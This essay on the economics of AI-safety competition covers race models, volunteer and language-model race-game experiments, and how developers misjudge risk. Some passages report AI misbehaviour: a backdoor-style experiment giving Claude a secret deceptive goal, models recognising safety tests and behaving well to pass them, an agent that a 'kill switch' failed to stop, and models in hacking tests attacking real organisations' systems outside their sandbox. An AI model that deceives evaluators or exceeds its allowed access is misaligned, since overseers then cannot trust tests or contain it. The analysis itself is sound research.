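- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, because the extra growth is worth more to them than the danger.
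- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing can last. Each firm does best by doing what the other does.
- Above (1 − g)α, a firm would want to slow down even if its rival always raced, so permanent racing can't last, but pacing can.

Suppose full-speed progress adds 30% a year to a firm's own profit and takes 20% a year from its rival's, and safety advances at half of full speed. The cutoffs are then hazards of 5% and 15% a year. At a hazard of 10%, both firms would prefer that both pace, yet they could get stuck in a race because a firm that slows down alone falls behind. A stronger effect of a rival's progress, β, widens the range between the cutoffs. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs.

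In the middle range, the threat of a race can deter both firms from speeding up. Each holds a slower pace as long as the other does, and races if the other speeds up. The threat is weaker if firms can keep new models secret until release, because a firm that speeds up then gains a lead before its rival can respond.

With the same numbers and a discount rate of 15% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's condition implies that pacing can continue despite a secret period of up to about six months if the hazard is 5.5% a year, about a year if it is 6%, and nearly six years if it is 10%. Transparency therefore matters most when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

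This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams are safer when they know less. But those teams choose only once, so they can use information to judge how close the race is, but not to respond when a rival speeds up. Real developers make repeated decisions, so the case for openness is probably stronger than the older model suggests, provided developers can respond before a lead becomes decisive.

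Pacing also has to begin before the firms are far above the safe level. After that, they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so they keep racing.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make companies wait too long. Choi and colleagues extend their single-company model to two companies, each of which can release a technology now or test it privately and decide later. The first to release gets a larger share of the later market. Because the companies' technologies are similar, if one is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe too.

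Suppose two companies are each developing a technology that has a 70% chance of being safe, and private tests would show for certain whether it is. Releasing early costs a company $1 billion on balance, mainly because of liability, but a head start would raise its share of a later $10 billion market from 50% to 70%. If the technologies are either both safe or both unsafe, the head start has an expected value of 0.70 × 0.20 × $10 billion, or $1.4 billion. That exceeds the $1 billion cost, so both companies release early. Their head starts cancel out, and each loses $1 billion.

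If the risks are independent, both technologies are safe only 49% of the time. The head start is then worth $980 million, and both companies wait. A head start has no value when the rival's product fails, because the leader would have the market to itself anyway. Companies that build their models in similar ways may therefore be more tempted to rush.

When private tests are poor and the technologies are alike, a company can best learn whether its own technology is safe by watching a rival release first. Each company may then hold back and let the other take the risk, even when the two would earn more in total if both released early. In Choi and colleagues' general model, competition tends to make companies rush when the chance of an unsafe technology is fairly low and wait too long when it is higher. When the chance is very high, competition has no effect, because no company would release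 early with or without a rival.

Two companies sometimes rush to release out of "fear of missing out". Each would be willing to wait if it expected the other to wait, but releases early because it expects the other to do so. Reliable news that a rival is waiting could stop this kind of rush, but not one in which each company does better by releasing early whatever its rival does.

The model assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm. The warning about waiting too long therefore applies more to faulty products than to irreversible disasters.

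### The basic example with a rival

In the basic example, a developer with $1 trillion to lose spends about $611 million on safety. Now suppose that every $100 million it spends also raises its chance of losing a $100 billion lead by 0.3 percentage points. That is an expected loss of $300 million, so each safety dollar costs three more dollars of lead. The developer now minimises

s + 3s + p(s) · L

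Each dollar spent on safety must now prevent $4 of expected loss instead of $1, so the developer stops spending when the remaining risk is four times as high. Each $100 million halves the risk, so stopping two halvings sooner cuts safety spending by $200 million, to about $411 million. The chance of disaster rises from about 1 in 6,900 to about 1 in 1,700. If each dollar spent on safety reduced the value of the developer's lead by more than about $68, the developer would spend nothing on safety.

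If rivals make the same calculation and all cut their safety effort equally, none gains a lead and each takes on four times the risk. A rule that made all of them spend $200 million more would leave their relative positions unchanged and bring each back to $611 million.

That is still far below the $1,276 million that would be best for society. Competition causes $200 million of the total shortfall of about $864 million, and harm to people outside the company causes the rest, so ending the race would not by itself make developers as careful as society needs. In Gan's result, competition is usually the larger cause, partly because he compares racing labs with what would be best for the labs themselves, which leaves out harm to the public.

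### When competition does not lower safety

A developer with a large enough lead can take full precautions. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the lead is large enough once it matches the enmity between developers. Frontier developers probably can't rely on having such a lead if their leads are as short as Amodei believes.

Competition also does little harm when safety work barely slows a developer down. Moving a few engineers to security might hardly shrink its lead, while holding back a finished model for six weeks could shrink it a lot. Competition should therefore discourage release delays and lengthy testing more than it discourages safeguards that run in the background.

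Competition can increase spending on safety work that also improves the product. If each dollar spent on safety recovered 50 cents through more reliable products, the developer in the basic example would spend $100 million more than before. This fits Tsoy's finding that competing firms may invest heavily in preventing small failures.

A shared fear of disaster can also restrain rivals. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay, disputes the common view that developers are trapped in an arms race. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Suppose instead that a developer values winning at 100, a rival's victory at 60, a world without the AI at 80, and extinction at zero. Suppose also that each AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and that two racing developers are equally likely to win.

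Suppose only the winner's AI is dangerous. If its rival races, a developer expects a payoff of 56 from racing and 42 from stopping. If its rival stops, the developer expects 70 from racing and 80 from stopping. Each developer therefore wants to do whatever the other does, and a trustworthy agreement would be enough to stop them both. If the loser also releases its AI and the risks are independent, the payoff from racing against a racing rival falls to 39, below the 42 from stopping, so stopping is better whether the rival races or stops.

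This restraint depends on what developers believe about the danger. With the numbers used for Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that estimates the hazard at 2% a year would race even if its rival were pacing, while one that estimates it at 20% would slow down even if its rival were racing.

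## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

Race models predict what competitors would do, assuming they calculate carefully and care only about their payoffs. To see how people behave, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid volunteers to race against one another in a simple game. The experiment is part of a wider project that, according to Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, also aims to test sanctions, rewards and safety agreements on human players. Another team has since had language models play the same game.

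### The game

The game comes from the repeated race of Han and colleagues. Two players each run a company. In every round, they choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then see each other's choice. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The points for each round match the earlier example in which nobody catches unsafe play. Choosing Safe earns 1 point if the rival chooses Safe and 0.6 if the rival chooses Unsafe. Choosing Unsafe earns 2.4 and 2 points in the same two cases, which is 1.4 more each time.

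The race lasts at least five rounds. It has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so the average race has nine rounds. The company that has gone furthest wins a prize of 100 points, and in a tie each gets 50.

Unsafe choices raise the chance of a setback at the end:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × (Unsafe rounds / all rounds)

A player who suffers a setback loses everything they earned in the race. Only the winner, or both players in a tie, can suffer one. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%.

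### A race worked by hand

Suppose Anna and Ben play nine rounds with a maximum risk of 60%. If both always choose Safe, they take no risk and tie. Each earns 59 points, 9 from the rounds and 50 from the prize.

Now suppose Ben chooses Unsafe in the first round and Safe in the other eight. He finishes on 9.5 steps and Anna on 9, so he wins the whole prize and has 110.4 points. His chance of a setback is 60% × 1/9, or 6.7%, so his expected score is 103 points. Anna gets 8.6.

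Anna can see after the first round that she is half a step behind. If she chooses Unsafe in the second round and Safe from then on, the two tie again and each expects 56 points. But then Ben has the same reason to pull ahead in the third round. If both choose Unsafe in all nine rounds, they still tie, and each expects only 27.2 points.

The table gives the expected points for a nine-round race at each level of risk.

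| Player's own choices | Rival's choices | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

Choosing Unsafe for a single round against a Safe rival brings a large gain even when the maximum risk is 90%. When the maximum risk is 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe, so choosing Unsafe isn't really a mistake at that level. Once the maximum risk is above about 13%, the two Safe players do better.

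### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for research volunteers, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time. The players were 28 years old on average, and 44% were South African. Each received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. A point was worth 2 pence, so the prize for winning the race was £2.

From the second round onward, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference.

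The payoffs may be one reason. Suppose a rival chooses Unsafe in five rounds out of nine, which is about average. A player who always chooses Safe loses the race and earns 7 points. A player who chooses Unsafe six times wins by half a step. When the maximum risk is 90%, that player has a 60% chance of a setback but still expects about 46 points. If most rivals take some risks, a player who takes none can expect far fewer points than one who takes some, at either maximum risk level.

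The higher rate of Unsafe play at 10% is hard to interpret. The researchers added the 10% version later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

Players' attitude to risk didn't predict their behaviour either. Before the race, each player picked one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a flip between 2 and 70. People who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

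### Copying the rival and falling behind

After these predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. Patterns found this way are more likely to be due to chance than the results of tests planned in advance.

The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals. For a player who was level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. In the researchers' pre-planned regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the figure drops to 1.3 times and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players favored Unsafe anyway. But the baseline could also hide some real copying, since players who copy each other end up making similar choices.

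The effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people play unsafely, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048). The result was not significant when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the regression (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were more likely to choose it again, possibly because choosing Unsafe is how players get ahead.

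Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the effect to a fear of falling behind, but the rules provide a simpler explanation. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up can choose Unsafe and collect the extra 1.4 points each round without risk.

The experiment also can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition, because every player had a rival and played for the same prize. Measuring this would require a comparison group that played alone or for a smaller prize.

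### A model of players who imitate success

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model, in which strategies spread when they earn more. Its 100 simulated players use four strategies:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

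From time to time a player compares its strategy, B, with another player's strategy, A. If their average payoffs are f_B and f_A, the player switches to A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(f_A − f_B)))

β measures how strongly payoffs guide imitation. Players also switch to a random strategy now and then.

With β at 2, players switch to a strategy that earns one point more 88% of the time. Always Unsafe is then the most common strategy when the maximum risk is 10%, and the strategy that opens with Unsafe and then copies its rival is the most common at 60%. At 90%, Conditionally Safe is the most common and Unsafe play almost disappears. Conditionally Safe does well partly because, against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, it stays half a step behind, never wins and so never faces a setback.

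Always Safe does badly at every level of risk, because a rival can open with one Unsafe round and win the prize at little risk.

Real players switched much less sharply, and the model fits them best with β at 0.01. At that value, a player switches to a strategy with a 50-point advantage only 62% of the time. People choosing among the four strategies at random would play Unsafe half the time, and the real rates of 56% to 64% are not far from that. The fit is therefore weak evidence that people reason as the model describes, but it shows that copying and a good deal of randomness could produce similar results.

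### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game, each against a copy of itself. Five of the seven are small and cheap, although the full title calls the models "frontier".

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Typical behaviour |
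|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Mostly Safe at every level of risk |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Mostly Safe, but often followed the rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Unsafe at 10% risk, Safe at high risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | About half Unsafe at every level of risk |
| People | 56% | Very varied |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Always Unsafe at 10% risk, 54% Unsafe at 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% | 84% Unsafe at 10% risk, 63% at 90% |
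| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Always Unsafe at 10% risk, 70% Unsafe at 90% |

The phrase "extreme policies" in the title means that most models kept to a few nearly fixed patterns of play, not that they were all reckless. An algorithm sorted the first five rounds of every race into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. GPT-5-nano used three of them 95% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 used only two. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, since about half of its races fitted none of the patterns.

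Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10%, where two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. It chose Unsafe 33% of the time overall, so it must have almost always chosen Safe at 60% and 90%, where two Safe players do far better. This extreme policy worked well for both players because Claude was playing a copy of itself.

The greater variety among people is unsurprising, because the human results come from 340 individuals, while each set of model results comes from one model given the same instructions repeatedly. It might be fairer to compare one model with one person who played 60 times, or the 340 people with a large mixture of models. GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as the human average, but its choices followed different patterns, so a similar average doesn't make a model a good substitute for people.

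When the researchers changed their description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-loving, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. A company that let a language model make such decisions might therefore get whatever attitude to risk it had written into the instructions.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model that is not among the seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. A model like this can make plausible moves even when it cannot work out who is ahead.

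### Races with more companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. In each round, the companies divide 4 points in proportion to their speed, and each company that chooses Safe gives up 1 point. With five companies, each has a net loss of 0.2 points if all choose Safe and a gain of 0.8 if all choose Unsafe.

Adding companies did not steadily increase Unsafe play. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. This is weak evidence against the theoretical models in which more competitors mean more danger, because there were only ten races for each combination of language model, group size and risk, and adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

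With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, which looks like the falling-behind effect. When the description called for high risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect the same problem as in the human results, namely that companies often lead because they have already played Unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same whatever its position.

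### What carries over to companies

The human players could win a prize of £2. Someone who gambles with £2 might be far more careful with a company worth billions, or less careful if most of the money belonged to other people. The exact rates of Unsafe play are therefore very weak evidence of how often developers would skimp on safety.

The screen also showed each player's current risk, which developers can't see. Even so, people didn't play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%, which suggests that measuring risk accurately may not be enough to make people more careful when a rival is close behind.

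A more serious difference is that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The game therefore leaves out harm to other people, one of the main reasons developers might under-invest in safety. Adding such harm could make players more or less cautious. Some people who would gamble with their own £2 would refuse to gamble with a stranger's life, while others would take more risks if someone else bore the harm. Players who lost the race were also safe from setbacks, whereas a developer in second place can still cause a disaster.

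Finally, each player decided alone, while companies have managers, safety teams and investors who may disagree. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a slightly closer match, 43 role-playing games run between 2020 and 2024 in which small teams acted as governments and technology companies. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. The simulated companies usually ended up racing. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally, and some teams signed agreements and then secretly broke them.

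These are the impressions of three organisers who had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. The organisers filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The reports are still a useful reminder that a company can hide its choices, which nobody could do in the experiment with volunteers.

The tendency to copy a rival is the finding most likely to carry over to AI developers, because people often do the same in other repeated games. Copying could improve safety as well as harm it, since a developer that visibly takes care might encourage its rivals to take care too. But the volunteers saw each other's choices after every round. A developer can see when a rival releases a model but usually can't see how thoroughly the rival tested it, so speed may be much easier to copy than caution.

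## Acting without knowing the size of the risk

The volunteers in the race experiment could see their current risk on a screen, but an AI developer has to estimate it from tests that can miss problems and a short history with no catastrophe. Several things may lead a company to underestimate the risk or do too little about it.

### What a safety dollar buys

Anthropic told investors in its 2026 prospectus that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, Wang and Soni reported. The company called the work "resource-intensive" and said it must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety. It also wrote that there can be "no assurance that our efforts will be successful", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

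Anthropic's researchers had similar doubts in 2023. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a meeting about a plan to give a version of Claude a secret goal, using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and then see whether standard training removed the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, warned that standard training might always remove it, which would mean Anthropic already had a solution without knowing. Hubinger, who was presenting the plan, agreed but said that result could also mean the researchers hadn't tried hard enough to make the model deceptive.

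Doubt of this kind shouldn't reduce spending by much. Suppose the developer in the basic example thinks there is a 50% chance that its safety work does nothing. Each dollar then prevents half as much expected loss, so the developer stops one halving sooner and spends $511 million instead of $611 million. The best level of spending for society also falls by $100 million, so the gap between the two stays the same.

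If safety work is certain to help, the best amount to spend can even rise when the work costs more. When each halving of the risk costs $1 billion instead of $100 million, the same developer should spend about $2.8 billion. If each halving costs more than about $6.9 billion, it should spend nothing. Managers who disagree about how well safety work performs could therefore defend very different budgets, and any of them would be hard to prove wrong.

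Safety spending could fall much further if managers demand the kind of proof that a product team can give. A product team can point to revenue, but a safety team can't easily prove that it prevented an accident. This seems a likely way for safety to lose budget arguments, but it is a conjecture. Anthropic didn't disclose in its prospectus how much it spends on safety research or how it decides the amount.

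### Models that recognise a test

Tests before release should reduce the uncertainty, but models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. Anthropic told investors that this places "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

Suppose one new model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and a test catches it 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes has a 1 in 91 chance of being dangerous. Now suppose that half of the dangerous models the test would have caught recognise the test and behave well during it. The test then catches only 45% of dangerous models, and one that passes has about a 1 in 17 chance of being dangerous. A developer that didn't know some models were doing this would put the remaining risk at about a fifth of its true level.

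This error mostly makes models look safer than they are, because a model that recognises a test usually has more reason to look safe than dangerous. Tests of ability have a similar bias, because testers can easily miss something a model can do but rarely credit it with an ability it lacks. Anthropic warned that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities during training, which it may discover only after the model has been released and a serious incident has occurred. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough, and can't guarantee that it will identify every ability it ought to restrict.

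Developers may also have too little time to assess the risk. Anthropic's models now help build their successors, and the company told investors that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. It also said that a model could pass on its flaws to later models in ways that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", CBS News reported.

Warnings in a prospectus can be routine, but thezvi thinks Anthropic downplayed the danger a lot and treated controlling its models as a fairly ordinary problem.

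### Fifty safe releases

A developer might hope to learn the true risk from experience instead. That works well for common failures, such as made-up answers, and badly for rare disasters. If each release carries a 1% risk of disaster, the chance that 50 releases in a row go safely is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61, or 61%

A company with this record could easily conclude too early that it had solved the problem. A manager who starts out thinking the risk per release is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% should still give the 1% figure a 38% chance after 50 safe releases. At a 1% risk per release, it takes about 300 releases for the chance of at least one disaster to reach 95%. At a 0.1% risk, it takes about 3,000.

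Those figures assume that every release is equally dangerous, but earlier models were less capable, so their record is weaker evidence about the next one. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that much of Anthropic's confidence in its Opus 4.6 model rested on similarity to earlier models, which many people had used without signs of intentional misbehaviour. This is reasonable evidence when the two models differ only slightly and someone would have noticed the earlier one misbehaving. Anthropic had other evidence too, as its *Risk Report* (2026) lists training incentives and the results of pre-release tests alongside experience with prior models.

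A safe record can also change who wins arguments inside a company. If an employee warns of a 1% risk and her estimate is right, nothing will go wrong 99 times out of 100, and her colleagues may come to see her as an alarmist.

### The most optimistic developer moves first

When several developers can each release a dangerous technology, the one that thinks it safest effectively decides whether it is released. Suppose the true risk is 10% and five developers estimate it independently. Their estimates follow a bell curve centered on the true risk, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The lowest of the five estimates will average about 4.2%.

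Suppose also that each developer will go ahead if it thinks the risk is below 5%, which is close to Jones's cutoff for AI that brings only economic growth. If the true risk is 10%, no developer should go ahead.

| Developers | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 16% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 29% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 82% |

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). It arises even if every developer is honest, wants the best for everyone and gains nothing by being first. In practice it may be worse, since people who start AI companies were probably already more optimistic than average.

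One remedy is for developers to give weight to one another's judgement. If the five in the example all followed the average of their estimates, the chance that they went ahead would fall from 58% to about 1.3%. Averaging helps much less when everyone makes the same mistake, for example by relying on tests that models can recognise as tests.

The mathematics is sound, but nobody knows how much real developers' estimates differ. Developers often describe the risk in words rather than numbers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), for example, call the risk that Anthropic's own models might act against people's wishes "very low, but not fully negligible". Another company could use the same phrase for a risk ten times as large.

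### Safety that buyers can't see

Customers who would pay for a safer model may not get one if they can't tell which models are safe. The economist George Akerlof explained a similar problem with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Buyers can't distinguish good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), so they offer a price based on average quality. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who stop selling, and the average quality falls.

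AI developers can choose how good their product is, but the result is much the same. Suppose careful development costs an extra $10 per customer, and customers would pay $15 more for a model they knew to be safe. If half of developers are careful and nobody can tell which, customers will pay an extra $7.50 for any model. Each careful developer then loses $2.50 per customer on its safety work, while each careless one collects the $7.50 without doing that work. As developers stop being careful, the extra payment shrinks toward zero. Eventually no developer is careful, even though customers would have paid enough to cover the cost of careful development.

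Investors have trouble judging safety too. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's long list of risks might make it hard for investors to decide whether to buy shares. In The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, Margaret O'Mara, a historian of the technology industry, called AI "a bit of a black box" and contrasted it with the dotcom companies, which could promise "big, safe growth". Anthropic told investors it believes the market will reward trustworthy AI.

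Anthropic's belief may hold for reliability and data security, but customers can't easily check how well a developer protects against rare disasters. Outside audits could give them better information, but wouldn't give them a reason to pay for protecting other people. Nobody knows how much revenue careful developers lose because buyers can't tell which developers are careful.

### When finding a danger is expensive

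Information is usually worth having because people can ignore what turns out to be useless, but it may not be worth having for a company that has promised to act on what it finds. Developers' safety policies commonly require stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, so a bad result can cost the developer money.

Suppose a test costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of finding a danger. Fixing the danger would take six weeks and cost the developer $1.3 billion in gross profit. If nobody fixed it, there would be a 5% chance of an accident that costs the developer $6 billion and other people $60 billion.

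Without a duty to act, the developer would ignore a bad result, since the delay costs $1.3 billion and saves it only $300 million on average. The test would be a waste of $10 million. With a duty to act, the test costs the developer an expected $270 million and saves it $60 million, so it would rather not know. Once other people's losses count, however, the test prevents $660 million of expected harm, and running it is well worth the cost. (Users' losses from the delay would reduce this benefit.)

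The law could either discourage or encourage safety testing. A company that never ran a test can claim it didn't know about the danger, but a court might find it negligent for skipping an obvious test.

Evidence of developers avoiding tests is hard to find, because a test that nobody ran leaves little trace. There is some evidence of one developer, Anthropic, looking for danger and accepting some burden when it found signs of it. In May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 after its evaluators found that the model might help novices make biological weapons, even though they hadn't established that it could. Later that year, it published the report by Bowman and colleagues together with an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. These cases don't show how many tests Anthropic would run if each bad result meant a six-week delay.

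A company can also run the test and then interpret the result generously. If its policy asks only for a strong argument that a model is safe, and its own managers decide what counts as strong, a worrying result may have few consequences for the company. The company then has less reason to avoid testing, but the tests also protect people less.

### Learning by trial and error

David Robinson thinks OpenAI relies far too much on finding problems after they appear. He worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its policy on dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. He resigned and published his criticism in The Atlantic in October 2026.

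OpenAI follows an approach it calls "iterative deployment", in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He wrote that the failures grow as systems become more capable, and pointed to the Hugging Face break-in and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an AI agent. He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection so that one human error can't cause a disaster. He also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable models.

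According to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It is also working more with outside evaluators and trying to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

There is a good case for gradual release. Laboratory tests can't reproduce everything that millions of users will try, and failures in a weak model usually do less harm than failures in a strong one. A developer that kept its models private for years might then release a very powerful system without having seen how people use its models. Robinson's comparison partly supports this. As Tom's Hardware noted, nuclear engineers and aviation experts learned many of their safety lessons from disasters, some of which killed many people.

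Gradual release is better at revealing common faults than rare ones. Suppose a developer lets a small group use a model 100,000 times before a wider release that will bring a billion uses. A fault that appears once in 10,000 uses will almost certainly appear in the trial, probably about ten times. A fault that appears once in 100 million uses has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in the trial, but will appear about ten times after the wider release. The developer can fix it then, but that will be too late if its first appearance causes an irreversible disaster rather than a wrong answer.

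Gradual release also can't prevent accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in, so Robinson has good reason to ask for stronger protection inside the company. His case against gradual release in general is weaker, because the incidents show that OpenAI's approach sometimes fails but don't show that another approach would have revealed the same problems in time.

### Should doubt make developers more careful?

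In the basic model, doubt about the starting risk doesn't change how much a developer should spend on safety, because only the average risk matters. A developer that thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 2% should spend the same $611 million as one that is sure it is 1%.

Uncertainty about the risk does justify caution when the harm is irreversible and waiting would reveal more about the risk. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion. A new AI would make it worth $120 billion if all goes well and nothing if there is a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, so it averages 10%. Building the AI immediately gives the company an expected value of 0.90 × $120 billion, or $108 billion, which is more than the $100 billion it is worth if it does nothing.

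Now suppose a year of research would show which risk is correct. If it is 1%, the company builds the AI and expects to be worth $118.8 billion. If it is 19%, the company cancels the project and keeps its $100 billion. Waiting is therefore worth $109.4 billion on average, or $1.4 billion more than building at once. If the company already knew the risk was exactly 10%, it would learn nothing by waiting.

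That advantage disappears quickly if a rival might build the AI first. Suppose the rival's AI would carry the same risk and, if safe, would leave the company worth $100 billion. The company should then wait only if the chance of the rival building its AI during the year is below about 7%. A company that doubted it could stop the danger by waiting would also see less reason to find out how large it was.

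Even in a race, uncertainty about a risk can prompt precautions that cause little delay. Anthropic could apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and still sell it, so uncertainty about the danger was enough to justify them. But Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is part of staying at the frontier, according to Wang and Soni. Ten days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, the company released a new version of Opus. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a sign that the company will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

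## Responsibility spread over many teams and companies

Often, several companies could do the same safety research, or several teams in one company could follow up the same warning, so each can leave the job to the others. A developer that will slow down only if its rivals do is also waiting for others to act.

### Safety work that rivals can use

Companies free ride when they benefit from work that others pay for. If one developer publishes a better test for dangerous abilities, a training method, or an accident report that shows other companies what to fix, every rival can use it for free. A developer's security and monitoring mainly protect its own models, so rivals can't free ride on them in the same way.

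The basic model can illustrate how free riding could reduce safety spending. Suppose a disaster at any of five developers would cost each of them $1 trillion, and safety research by any of them lowers the risk for all. A developer on its own would spend about $611 million. The five together would spend the same total, because beyond that another dollar saves each of them less than a dollar. If four had already spent a combined $500 million, the fifth would add about $111 million. The total that minimizes the five companies' combined spending and expected losses is about $843 million.

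Some shared work has to be done only once, such as finding a flaw in a test that many companies use. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. Any of n companies can do the job at a cost of c. If nobody does it, each loses b, which is larger than c. Each company would prefer that another did the job, but would rather do it itself than see it left undone.

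Suppose the companies can't agree on who will do it, and each leaves it to the others with probability q. No company has a reason to change its behaviour when doing the job costs as much as it expects to lose by leaving it:

c = b · q^(n−1)

The chance that nobody does the job is then

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

The table shows the result when the job costs $10 million and leaving it undone would cost each company $100 million.

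| Companies | Chance that a given company does the job | Chance that nobody does | Chance that two or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% | 81% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% | 76% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% | 72% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 70% |

Adding companies never raises the chance of neglect above c/b, which is 10% here. The cost of the job matters more. If the job cost $50 million, two companies would neglect it 25% of the time and ten would neglect it 46% of the time.

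The companies also waste money, since two or more usually do the same work. Naming one company in advance would solve both problems. That company would have no reason to back out, because it would know that nobody else would do the work. This makes the volunteer's dilemma much easier to fix than a race, in which a company can gain by breaking an agreement.

Experiments haven't confirmed the prediction that larger groups fail more often, even though each person tends to help less in a larger group. Publishing safety work can also benefit the company that does it, as Amodei's argument about recruitment suggests. Free riding is therefore a good reason to expect too little shared research, but not a reliable way to estimate the shortfall.

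### One faulty test and four developers

In tests dating back to April 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into the systems of real organisations. All four companies were clients of Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests models for hacking ability. Its simulated networks should have had no connection to the internet, but some did, and the models attacked real targets as if those targets were part of the exercise.

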